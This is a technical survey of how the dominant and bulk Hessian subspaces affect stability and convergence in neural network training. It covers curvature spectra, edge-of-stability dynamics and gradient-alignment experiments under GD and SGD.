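# Dominant and bulk Hessian subspaces in neural network training: their effects on stability and convergence speed

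## Curvature, step size and the two subspaces

Training a neural network means searching for values of its many adjustable parameters that keep its errors small on a set of examples. The training loss is a single number that measures those errors. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape and the parameter values as a position on the map, the landscape curves upward sharply along a few directions and is close to flat along nearly all the others. Every training step moves the parameters partly along the sharply curved directions and partly along the flat ones. The question is whether these two parts of the step affect training differently, and in particular whether one determines if training stays stable and the other determines how fast the loss falls.

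### The gradient and the Hessian

Write θ for the list of all p parameters and L(θ) for the training loss. The gradient, g = ∇L(θ), is the vector of the loss's first derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent (GD) steps the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The person training the network chooses the learning rate, or step size, η, which is a small positive number. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) computes the gradient from the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch, so each step takes less computation but is noisier. For example, *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) used batches of 50 examples from training sets of 1,000 or 5,000.

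The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current point. The Hessian, H = ∇²L(θ), is the p × p matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move. Because H is symmetric, it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, uₚ. Each eigenvector uᵢ is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Near the current point, the loss along uᵢ is approximately a parabola with second derivative λᵢ. The eigenvalues are usually sorted from largest to smallest, and the largest, λ₁, is called the sharpness.

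"Steep" and "flat" in this literature refer to curvature. A direction is flat if λᵢ is near zero, but the loss can still fall gently along it for a long way. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) note in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that "flat" in their usage means low curvature, which does not imply a vanishing gradient. This distinction is central to much of the dispute because descending a long, gentle slope can account for most of the loss that training has yet to remove.

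### Splitting a step in two

The dominant subspace at θ is the span of the first k eigenvectors, Sₖ(θ) = span{u₁, …, uₖ}, and the bulk subspace is its orthogonal complement. (Gur-Ari and colleagues say "top" where later authors say "dominant".) For a classifier, k is usually the number of classes, because roughly that many eigenvalues are clearly separated from the rest. Language models have no such obvious count, and *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the largest few tens of eigenvalues as enough to define the dominant subspace. In both cases the bulk is far larger. For example, a ten-class network with 200,000 parameters has 10 dominant dimensions and 199,990 bulk dimensions.

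A projector carries out the split. It is the matrix

Pₖ = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + uₖuₖᵀ

Multiplying a vector v by Pₖ finds the component of v along each of the first k eigenvectors, adds those components together and drops the rest. The complementary projector, I − Pₖ, keeps exactly what Pₖ drops. Any gradient therefore splits into a dominant and a bulk part,

g = Pₖg + (I − Pₖ)g

and since the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to ‖g‖². The same operation works on an update, meaning the change in the parameters that an optimizer actually makes. For plain GD the update is just −ηg. Optimizers that keep a memory of past gradients, or rescale each parameter separately, can send the update in quite a different direction from the gradient.

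The split into dominant and bulk subspaces is defined at a particular θ. As θ moves, H changes and the subspaces can rotate, so experiments that project updates have to recompute Pₖ during training. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the dominant subspace changes little over hundreds of steps, even when the individual eigenvectors inside it turn quickly. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) re-examines that finding with a measure that divides the subspace's movement by the size of the parameter update. This correction is sensible because any subspace will look steady while the parameters hardly move.

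### Why steep directions limit the step

One dimension is enough to see why the two parts might behave differently. Take L(x) = ½λx² with λ positive, which has its minimum at zero. The gradient is λx, so a GD step gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλxₜ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ

Each step multiplies the signed distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the distance is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. If ηλ is between 0 and 1, x approaches the minimum from one side. If ηλ = 1, it reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1 and 2, the factor is negative, so x crosses the minimum at each step but lands closer to it. Above 2, the factor is below −1, so x crosses the minimum and lands farther from it each time. GD is therefore stable only if the curvature λ is below the stability threshold 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01.

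A quadratic loss in many dimensions reduces to this one-dimensional case. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) shows that each coordinate along a Hessian eigenvector evolves independently, with curvature λᵢ. Its example has eigenvalues 20 and 1. With η = 0.09, the factors 1 − ηλᵢ are −0.8 and 0.91, and GD converges. With η = 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89. The flat coordinate now converges slightly faster, but one coordinate above the threshold is enough to make the whole run diverge.

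Song and colleagues use a more lopsided quadratic:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

Here x is the steep direction, with curvature 1000, and y the flat one, with curvature 1. Training starts at (1, 1) with η = 0.0001, so each step shrinks x by 10% and y by 0.01%. The loss is initially 500.5 and falls rapidly for the first few dozen steps. After about 33 steps, the two directions contribute equally to the remaining loss. After 100, x contributes less than a millionth of the loss, while y has fallen only from 1 to 0.99 and its contribution from 0.5 to 0.49. Nearly all the remaining training time is spent reducing y, which needs about 10,000 steps to fall by a factor of e (roughly 2.7).

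The obvious remedy is a larger learning rate, and the steep direction is what stands in the way.

| Learning rate η | Factor per step on x | Factor per step on y | Steps for y to fall by a factor of e | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.9999 | about 10,000 | converges |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | about 1,000 | x arrives in one step, y crawls |
| 0.0019 | −0.9 | 0.9981 | about 526 | x oscillates and shrinks |
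| 0.0021 | −1.1 | 0.9979 | about 476 | x diverges |

Gradient descent is stable along the steep direction, x, only if η is below 2/1000 = 0.002. At η = 0.0021, x grows to nearly 14,000 times its starting size in 100 steps. This limit slows progress along the flat direction, y, which takes about 500 steps to fall by a factor of e even at η = 0.002. Without the steep direction, η = 1 would be stable and y would reach its minimum in one step.

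The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures how severe this conflict is. *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the best fixed learning rate for a quadratic, which is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and shows that the slowest error is then multiplied by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step. With κ = 1000 that factor is 0.998, so even the best η takes about 500 steps to reduce the error by a factor of e. Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. At its best settings, it replaces κ with √κ in the formula, so the error eventually falls by a factor of e about every 16 steps. It also raises the stability threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the fraction of the old sum kept at each step.

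A more direct solution would be to use a separate learning rate in each direction. With 0.001 along x and 1 along y, both coordinates of this quadratic reach the minimum in one step. The dominant and bulk split appeals to optimizer designers for this reason. If a few steep directions limit the learning rate for all the others, treating those few separately should help.

The quadratic also shows that an experiment that discards one part of the update can give opposite results depending on when in training the discarding starts. Freezing x and moving only y from (1, 1) leaves almost all of the loss in place, because 500 of the 500.5 units lie along x. After 100 ordinary steps, freezing x no longer slows progress measurably. Moving only x reduces the loss quickly at first but then makes no further progress.

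The loss of a network is not a quadratic, but close to any point a quadratic approximates it. Let gᵢ be the component of the gradient along uᵢ. To second order, one GD step changes the loss by

L(θ − ηg) − L(θ) ≈ −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg = −η Σᵢ gᵢ²(1 − ½ηλᵢ)

The step along each direction lowers the loss if the curvature there is below 2/η, the same threshold as before, and raises it if the curvature is above. The approximation ignores changes in H during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that when full-batch GD drives a network's sharpness up to 2/η, training does not diverge as it would on a quadratic. Instead, the sharpness hovers near the threshold while the loss keeps falling unevenly, a regime they named the edge of stability.

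### Two definitions of alignment

To say how much of a gradient or update lies in the dominant subspace, researchers use a number between 0 and 1, the alignment. Two versions are in circulation. Song and colleagues compare lengths:

χₖ(v) = ‖Pₖv‖ / ‖v‖

*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (Zakarin and Singh, 2025) also uses the ratio of lengths, ‖Pₖg‖ / ‖g‖. Gur-Ari and colleagues use the ratio of squared lengths, ‖Pₖg‖² / ‖g‖², as does *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The second ratio is the square of the first, so results reported in the two forms aren't directly comparable. A length ratio of 0.95 is a squared ratio of about 0.90.

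Squared shares have an advantage over lengths because the dominant and bulk shares sum to 1. High length ratios can make the bulk part seem smaller than it is. When χₖ is 0.95, the bulk part is still 31% as long as the whole vector, not 5%, since √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31. Still, any substantial alignment is far above chance. In the ten-class network with 200,000 parameters, a random direction would have an expected dominant squared share of 10/200,000, or 0.00005.

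The result also depends on which vector goes into the formula. Gur-Ari and colleagues trained with SGD, but their figures use the gradient of the loss over the entire training set, evaluated at points that SGD visited. The noisy gradient that SGD follows at those points is a different vector, and so is the update of an optimizer with momentum.

The gradient can align almost entirely with the dominant subspace even when most of the remaining loss lies in the bulk. For a quadratic loss, at distance c from the minimum along a direction of curvature λ, the gradient component is λc and the remaining loss is ½λc², so high curvature can make the gradient large even where little loss remains. Song and colleagues give the example of the point (0.01, 0.5), where the gradient is (10, 0.5) and its alignment with the steep direction is 0.999. The remaining loss there is 0.05 along the steep direction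 and 0.125 along the flat one.

Noise-free GD soon leaves such points. In the run from (1, 1), the gradient starts almost entirely along x, has equal parts along x and y after about 66 steps, and has an alignment below 0.03 by step 100. SGD behaves differently because its noise keeps pushing x slightly away from zero, and a tiny displacement along a direction of curvature 1000 produces a large gradient.

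### Three views of what the parts do

Gur-Ari and colleagues found that after a short period of training the gradient lies mostly in the dominant subspace, and they suggested that "learning may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace". Their argument is first-order. A small GD step changes the loss by about −η‖g‖², so if Pₖg makes up nearly all of g, a step along Pₖg alone should lower the loss by nearly as much. This is sound for a single step, provided the linear approximation holds. On the quadratic, at the point (0.01, 0.5) with η = 0.0001, one step lowers the loss by about 0.0095 through x and 0.000025 through y. But the argument fails there over many steps, because movement along the steep direction can lower the loss by only 0.05 in total. Only experiments can show whether it also fails on networks.

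Song and colleagues hold that learning happens in the bulk subspace and that the gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace is "spurious". On this view, the steep directions matter mainly because they limit the step size. Zhou and colleagues hold that the size of the dominant part of the update governs stability, while the size of the bulk part governs convergence speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) takes the same side for Local SGD, in which several workers train separately between synchronizations, and *AMUSE* (2026) does so for Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes its updates.

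According to Zakarin and Singh, motion along the steep, dominant directions also limits curvature. A quadratic cannot represent this effect because its Hessian is the same everywhere. In a network, the curvature varies with the parameters, and *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows how oscillation can lower it. When the parameters oscillate along u₁, the third-order terms of the loss add a component to the gradient that points towards higher sharpness, so a step against the gradient reduces the sharpness.

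The last two views make different predictions about removing the dominant part of every update. If that part only limits the step size, removing it should do no harm and should allow a larger learning rate. If it also restrains curvature, sharpness should keep rising without it, and training should break down once curvature in the bulk directions also exceeds 2/η.

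## Measurements of the Hessian spectrum

Dividing parameter space into a dominant and a bulk subspace makes most sense if a network's Hessian has a few eigenvalues far above the rest. This is hard to check because the matrix is too large to write out in full. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) studied an image classifier with 28 million parameters, whose Hessian has about 784 trillion entries. At four bytes each, these would fill roughly 3 petabytes. Standard methods for finding all the eigenvalues also take time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters.

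### Measuring a matrix too large to store

Researchers get around this by multiplying vectors by H without ever forming H. For a fixed vector v,

Hv = ∇(gᵀv)

The computer calculates the gradient g, takes its inner product with v, and differentiates the result with respect to the parameters. This gives the Hessian-vector product, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Computing it over n training examples takes time proportional to np, as does computing a full-batch gradient.

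Hessian-vector products are enough to find the top eigenvectors. Each multiplication by H scales a vector's component along uᵢ by λᵢ. If λ₁ is ten times λ₂, five multiplications increase the weight of u₁ relative to u₂ by a factor of 100,000. Subspace iteration applies this to k vectors at once and makes them perpendicular again after each round, which stops them all from converging to u₁.

The Lanczos method needs fewer Hessian-vector products because it keeps the intermediate results. It builds m perpendicular vectors from v, Hv, H²v and so on. H reduces in this basis to a small m × m matrix T, with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. The largest eigenvalues of T quickly approach those of H, and the eigenvectors of T, converted back to parameter space, approximate the top uᵢ.

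For the millions of remaining eigenvalues, a smoothed histogram has to do. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, replaced each eigenvalue with a narrow Gaussian bump f of variance σ² and estimated the average

φ(t) = (1/p) Σᵢ f(λᵢ − t)

If v is a random vector whose entries have variance 1/p, the expected value of vᵀf(H − tI)v equals φ(t). A Lanczos run starting from v approximates vᵀf(H − tI)v by Σⱼ ωⱼ f(ℓⱼ − t), where the ℓⱼ are the eigenvalues of T and the ωⱼ are the squared first entries of its eigenvectors. Averaging over several random vectors reduces the noise. On a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough for an exact calculation, 80 Lanczos steps reproduced the exact value to within 10⁻¹⁴. Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 steps and σ² = 10⁻⁵ in their experiments. The bumps are then about 0.003 wide,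 so an eigenvalue of 0.001 is indistinguishable from zero in the histogram.

| Method | Result | Hessian-vector products | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace iteration, 128 rounds, k = 10 | top 10 eigenvectors | 1,280 | about 10 vectors of length p |
| Lanczos, 90 steps | top eigenvalues and eigenvectors | 90 | 90 vectors of length p |
| Density estimate, 10 random vectors, 90 steps each | smoothed histogram | 900 | 90 vectors of length p |
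| Lanczos run to completion | every eigenvalue | p | p vectors of length p |

A Hessian-vector product over the whole dataset takes about as much computation as one training pass through the data, although larger batches make it run faster. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the million-image dataset ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues needed about half the training time for a single random vector. Averaging over ten would therefore take about as long as five training runs. Papyan reduced storage to three vectors by omitting the step that keeps the Lanczos vectors perpendicular, but this produced spurious duplicate eigenvalues. Experiments that recompute the dominant subspace throughout training must repeat these computations, which helps explain why so many use small networks and a few thousand examples.

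### A few outliers above a dense bulk

The first measurements used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained some networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and others, with 18 to 434 parameters, to separate two clouds of points in a plane. For the two clouds, they found two isolated large eigenvalues, and the rest were concentrated near zero. Enlarging the network only added eigenvalues near zero, while spreading the clouds until they overlapped made the two large eigenvalues grow. They concluded that the outliers depend on the data and the bulk depends on the size of the network.

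In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues varied the number of classes. They generated 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of points in 100 dimensions and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units to classify them. The number of eigenvalues above the visible gap matched the number of clusters. But the count can depend heavily on the rule for placing the cutoff. In one run with five clusters, cutting at the largest difference between consecutive eigenvalues gave 2 outliers, while cutting at the largest ratio gave 17.

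Papyan's 2018 measurements extended the finding to networks of practical size. VGG11, with 28 million parameters, had roughly as many outlier eigenvalues as classes on several standard image datasets. Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the whole spectrum during training, using a ResNet-32 with 460,000 parameters on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images and networks with more than 10 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within the first 1% of steps. From then on, more than 99.99% of eigenvalues were close to zero.

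Many of the bulk eigenvalues close to zero are negative. At the end of training on ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues of ResNet-18 had a total magnitude of 0.434, compared with 0.449 for the positive ones. The loss therefore curves gently downward along many bulk directions, and the stability threshold 2/η doesn't limit steps along them.

Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the outliers depend on the architecture. Batch normalization rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over the current batch. When they removed it from networks that had it, the top eigenvalues moved far away from the bulk, and when they added it to networks without it, the outliers nearly disappeared. This seems to conflict with Papyan's results, in which a VGG11 with batch normalization still had clear outliers. Part of the explanation may be that batch normalization shrinks the gap between the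 outliers and the bulk without always closing it. The choice of statistics may matter too, since Ghorbani and colleagues found strong outliers again when they normalized with statistics from the full dataset instead of the current batch.

### Two sources of curvature

The chain rule splits the Hessian into two terms. Let z be the network's C outputs for one example, one per class, let J be the C × p matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the parameters, and let ℓ be the loss on that example. Then

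H = average of JᵀAJ + average of Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂z_c) ∇²z_c

where A is the C × C matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. It is all that would remain if the outputs were linear in the parameters. The second, which Zakarin and Singh call the functional Hessian, contains the curvature of the outputs themselves, weighted by how strongly the loss pushes on each output. For the usual losses G has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative curvature must come from the functional term.

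G also has limited rank. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, each example adds at most C − 1 to that rank. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the rank is at most 450,000, so more than 27 million of the 28 million directions in VGG11's parameter space have no Gauss-Newton curvature.

Papyan computed the spectra of G and the functional term separately. The outliers of the full Hessian appeared in G at nearly the same values and were absent from the functional term, which accounted for most of the bulk. Zakarin and Singh compared the terms by their energy, the sum of squared eigenvalues, in small networks trained on subsets of 5,000 images. G had far more energy than the functional term. After the early part of training, most of G's energy lay in the dominant subspace, where the functional term contributed almost none.

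Zakarin and Singh take their measurements as support for the common practice of approximating H by G, whereas Papyan reports that the functional term is never negligible. The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Squaring gives a single eigenvalue of 100 as much weight as 10,000 eigenvalues of 1, so a term can contribute little energy and still determine the shape of the bulk. The loss function may also contribute to the disagreement. Two of the three configurations that Zakarin and Singh report use squared error, for which A is constant. With cross-entropy, A shrinks as predictions become confident, and Papyan saw G rise to a peak and then fall until it was negligible beside the functional term. Both sets of measurements still support the conclusion that the dominant subspace's curvature comes from G.

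### Why the number of classes appears

With cross-entropy, G has a form that makes the role of classes visible. For one example, let q_c be the probability that the network assigns to class c, and let h_c be the gradient that the example would produce if c were its label. Papyan's derivation gives

G = average over examples of Σ_c q_c h_c h_cᵀ

A sum of outer products hhᵀ has large eigenvalues when many of the vectors h point the same way. For example, averaging hhᵀ over 1,000 perpendicular unit vectors gives 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, while averaging it over 1,000 copies of the same unit vector gives one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest zero.

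Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, found that these vectors cluster by the true class of the example. The C cluster centres lie far apart compared with the scatter around them, so they produce C outliers. The 2018 experiments tested this by subtracting the centres' contribution from G, and the outliers vanished. Early in training on ImageNet, the vectors grouped by the hypothetical label instead, then switched to the true class around epoch 10 in one network and epoch 18 in another.

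The count is often C − 1 because differences from an average are not independent. Let ḡ_c be the average loss gradient over the examples of class c, and π_c that class's share of the data. The full gradient is g = Σ_c π_c ḡ_c, so the differences d_c = ḡ_c − g satisfy Σ_c π_c d_c = 0. Any one of them follows from the others, and the matrix

B = Σ_c π_c d_c d_cᵀ

has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. With two equally common classes, d₁ = −d₂, and the only nonzero eigenvalue is ¼‖ḡ₁ − ḡ₂‖². The more the two classes pull the parameters in different directions, the larger it is.

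B describes how gradients vary between classes, and Liao and Kyrillidis give an argument connecting it to the Hessian in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*. For every example, Σ_c q_c h_c = 0, so the weighted average of the gradients for all the wrong labels points exactly opposite to the gradient for the right one. Papyan's cluster centres, with the same weights, therefore span the same space as the class-average gradients with each example weighted by the probability of its correct class. Dropping those probability weights changes the space little if gradients within a class are similar. Subtracting g then removes one direction and leaves C − 1. The removed direction is weak because g was much shorter than the individual ḡ_c in Liao and Kyrillidis's measurements.

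Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, gives a somewhat different count. The overall mean produces one eigenvalue above all the others, differences between classes produce the next C − 1, and pairs of true and hypothetical labels produce about C(C − 1) smaller ones. With ten classes, these groups contain 1, 9 and about 90 eigenvalues. The two accounts differ on whether the overall mean produces the strongest or the weakest of the C directions. Papyan's pattern is a schematic that also covers other matrices, such as those of a network's activations, so the eigenvalue from the overall mean need not stand out in every Hessian. On the count alone, k = C and k = C − 1 are therefore both defensible.

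### Stability of the dominant subspace

Measurements over time favour C − 1. To compare the dominant subspaces at two points in training, θ and θ′, Gur-Ari and colleagues used the overlap

overlap = (1/k) ‖UᵀU′‖²_F

where the columns of U and U′ are the top k eigenvectors at each point, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Liao and Kyrillidis show that when the Hessian changes smoothly and a gap separates the top k eigenvalues from the rest, 1 − overlap is at most a constant times ‖θ − θ′‖², so a small learning rate alone can keep the overlap between successive checkpoints close to 1.

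Their instability measure corrects for that distance:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖

An overlap of 0.99 gives an instability of 1 if the parameters have moved by 0.1, but only 0.1 if they have moved by 1. Because the numerator never exceeds 1, a very long movement makes the ratio small however much the subspace changes. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore count a subspace as stable only if the overlap is high and the instability is low.

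Researchers trained three networks with plain SGD, four times each, and compared checkpoints 100 or 300 steps apart for k = 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, every choice of k gave an overlap close to 1, except k = 5 in the convolutional network. But only k = 9, which is C − 1 for these ten-class problems, had consistently low instability. They suggest that a smaller k splits a group of eigenvectors that rotate among themselves, while a larger k adds directions that drift.

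Some experiments set k to the number of classes. With k = 10, the dominant subspace then probably contains nine steady directions and one unsteady one. The unsteady direction matters little if the experimenter recomputes the eigenvectors often, but it matters more if they use the same projector for hundreds of steps.

The third network had three convolutional layers with batch normalization. The overlap again stayed near 1, so its dominant subspace looked stable by the older measure, but the instability was high even for k = 9. The gap between the top nine eigenvalues and the rest had disappeared, and the space spanned by the d_c had an overlap of only about 0.6 with the top nine Hessian eigenvectors. This fits the near-absence of outliers that Ghorbani and colleagues saw with batch normalization. However, this network also had an extra layer, so the result can't be attributed to batch normalization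 alone.

Liao and Kyrillidis offer a partial explanation for why a gap brings stability. They analyse gradient flow, the limit of GD as the step size goes to zero. In that limit, ḡ_c changes at the rate −H_c g, where H_c is the Hessian of the loss on class c alone. Only the component of this change outside the span of the d_c can rotate that span. If curvature outside the span is small, so is that component, and the span rotates slowly. The argument covers the span of class gradients under noise-free training. They leave open why that span matches the Hessian's top eigenvectors so closely.

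### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, so it is formally a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and some are vastly more common than others, whereas Papyan's analysis assumes equally common classes. The matrix B weights each class's contribution by its share of the data, so rare tokens should tend to add small eigenvalues and common ones larger ones. The eigenvalues should therefore decline gradually rather than drop sharply after the first C − 1.

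Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the spectrum in *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* as a huge bulk of near-zero and negative eigenvalues with a small number of much larger positive ones. Their example is one feed-forward weight matrix from a toy LLaMA, a small version of Meta's language model. This is a block-wise spectrum, computed from the part of the Hessian that involves a single group of parameters. It takes less computation than the full spectrum but leaves out the curvature from several layers changing together. A block's sharpness cannot exceed that of the full Hessian and may be well below it, and its eigenvectors are generally not eigenvectors of the full Hessian.

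This evidence suggests that the Hessian spectrum of language models is very uneven. It is much weaker evidence for a natural boundary between dominant and bulk directions, because a spectrum with a clear gap and one with a smooth tail can both produce a lopsided histogram. Zhou and colleagues use a few tens of dominant directions, which is best read as a working choice of k.

The missing boundary between dominant and bulk eigenvalues does not affect the limit on the learning rate, which applies to each direction separately. However, tracking a fixed set of k directions requires a gap. If λₖ and λₖ₊₁ are nearly equal, a slight change in the Hessian can swap their eigenvectors, moving a direction from the dominant subspace to the bulk between one step and the next.

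### Curvature and remaining loss

The Hessian spectrum describes the curvature of the loss around one point. It determines the stability threshold for plain gradient descent there, but is much less useful for predicting how fast training will go. Ghorbani and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-32 that differed only in whether batch normalization used batch or full-dataset statistics. The largest eigenvalue was about the same in both throughout training, yet the full-dataset version trained much more slowly.

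They also tried to estimate how much of the loss lies in flat directions. In a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalization, eigenvalues very close to zero made up almost half of the eigenvalues' total magnitude, and they inferred that training has to make progress along those directions to succeed. But adding up eigenvalues gives the right shares of the loss only if the distance left to travel is similar in every direction, which the spectrum doesn't show. In the quadratic with curvatures 1000 and 1, most of the remaining loss shifts from the steep direction to the flat one during training, although the Hessian never changes.

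## Measurements of where gradients and updates point

Researchers compute the gradient at many points along a training run and measure how much of it lies in the dominant subspace, because the Hessian spectrum doesn't show which way training moves. The dispute over the two subspaces began with such a measurement by Gur-Ari and colleagues.

### A gradient concentrated in ten directions

"Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace" reports measurements on three ten-class image classifiers trained with SGD and cross-entropy loss: a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first two used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.1. At the start of training, little of the gradient's squared length lay in the span of the top ten Hessian eigenvectors. In all three networks, that share then rose quickly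 and levelled off near 1. Within this dominant subspace, the gradient's direction looked random relative to the individual eigenvectors.

Computing eigenvectors for many models takes a lot of time, so Gur-Ari and colleagues used a cheaper proxy for a longer list of cases. It needs only one Hessian-vector product:

overlap(g, Hg) = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

The overlap is the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. If the bulk had exactly zero curvature, the overlap could not exceed ‖Pₖg‖/‖g‖, so an overlap of 0.96 would mean that at least 92% of the gradient's squared norm lay in the dominant subspace. Average overlaps over the last 1,000 steps ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The fully connected network averaged 0.96 with the learning rate cut to 0.01 and 0.97 with batches of 256. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels averaged 0.86, and a convolutional network trained with Adam, an optimizer that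 combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter, averaged 0.89.

The proxy can be misleading because g and Hg are also parallel when g lies along a single bulk eigenvector with small positive curvature. On the quadratic with curvatures 1000 and 1, a gradient along the flat direction has an overlap of 1. The direct measurements on three networks are therefore better evidence than the longer list. The Adam figure describes the gradient at points Adam visited, which can differ greatly from Adam's update at those points.

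### When the inference would be sound

Gur-Ari and colleagues observed that the gradient lies mostly in the dominant subspace and that this subspace rotates slowly, so they inferred that learning may happen there. The slow rotation matters because if the subspace rotated quickly, steps that each lay within it could still add up to movement in thousands of directions.

For very small, noise-free steps, the argument can be made exact. In gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate

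−dL/dt = ‖g‖² = ‖Pₖg‖² + ‖(I − Pₖ)g‖²

If the dominant squared share stays at 0.95 over a stretch of training, movement in the dominant subspace accounts for 95% of the loss reduction over that stretch. This doesn't depend on a quadratic approximation or the shape of the loss.

Gur-Ari and colleagues also solved a small model in which all learning happens in the dominant subspace. The model is a linear classifier for two classes, with all the examples of each class at a single point. It has 2d parameters for d input features, but the loss changes along only two directions, and the gradient always lies in those two directions. In simulations with up to ten classes and a little scatter among the examples, the gradient still moved into the dominant subspace. The researchers offered the model as an illustration, not as a definitive explanation of what happens in deep networks.

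This model's flat directions have no slope, so the model leaves out any progress a deep network makes down gentle slopes in the bulk.

If the inference held for real networks, training would take place in an effectively convex region, because curvature in the dominant subspace is positive. This might partly explain why networks train so well despite a nonconvex loss. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature along each eigenvector, would also become practical, because it would need only the top k eigenvectors. Gur-Ari and colleagues proposed both ideas but warned that projecting the updates might change the spectrum or make the dominant subspace start to move.

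Another gap in the evidence is that the exact accounting applies to gradient flow, while the measurements come from SGD. Minibatch noise keeps pushing the parameters up the steep directions, so the gradient's large component in the dominant subspace may only be undoing displacements that recent batches caused.

### Switching the noise off

Song and colleagues tested this possibility on three small problems. They trained a three-layer fully connected network of width 200 on 5,000 MNIST digits, a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST2, a set of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative. They set k to the number of classes, which is 10 for the image problems and 2 for SST2. They used small learning rates of 0.01 for the fully connected network and 0.001 for the other two.

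Under SGD, as in the earlier results, the length ratio χₖ of the full-dataset gradient rose to near 1 after a few early steps and stayed there. The rise happened well before the networks had learned their training sets. When the running average of χₖ passed 0.95, the convolutional network classified about 53% of its training images correctly and the transformer about 69% of its sentences. The same pattern appeared with cross-entropy loss as with squared error, and in two standard image architectures, VGG11 and ResNet-8.

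When training of the fully connected network switched from SGD to full-batch GD after 20,000 steps, with the learning rate unchanged, the alignment dropped to near 0 almost at once. In the reverse experiment, it jumped from near 0 to near 1 as soon as SGD replaced GD. The training loss and the top eigenvalues changed smoothly through both switches. Sharpness was still rising steadily, so the run had not reached the edge of stability.

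GD and SGD also followed nearly the same path when started from the same point. At any given step, the distance between their parameters was far smaller than the distance either had travelled. Two runs can therefore have alignments of 0 and 1 even though they follow nearly the same path.

With this result, the gradient-flow argument counts against the original inference. When Song and colleagues trained all three networks from scratch with small-step GD, the alignment fell to near 0 after a few early steps and stayed there. These runs closely approximate gradient flow, so nearly all of the loss reduction after that point came from movement in the bulk. SGD took nearly the same path for the fully connected network, so nearly all of its overall progress should also have come from the bulk. The argument doesn't cover the first few steps, when the dominant subspace may have contributed substantially.

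Song and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to each full-batch step when training the fully connected network. The noise had a standard deviation of ησ per parameter, with σ set to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. More noise produced higher alignment. This noise had no preferred direction, so the alignment did not require noise that already pointed along the steep directions. In a second test, they trained with batches of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 5,000 examples. Smaller batches gave higher alignment, while the loss curves stayed close together.

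### Alignment without noise

The alignment also arises without gradient noise. Song and colleagues trained the fully connected network with full-batch GD at a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the earlier value, which lowers the stability threshold from 200 to 20. Sharpness rose to about 20 and hovered there. As it reached the threshold, χ₁₀ rose sharply and then stayed near 1. The convolutional network and the transformer behaved the same way at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.005. In these runs, the alignment comes from the parameters oscillating across the steep directions at the edge of stability.

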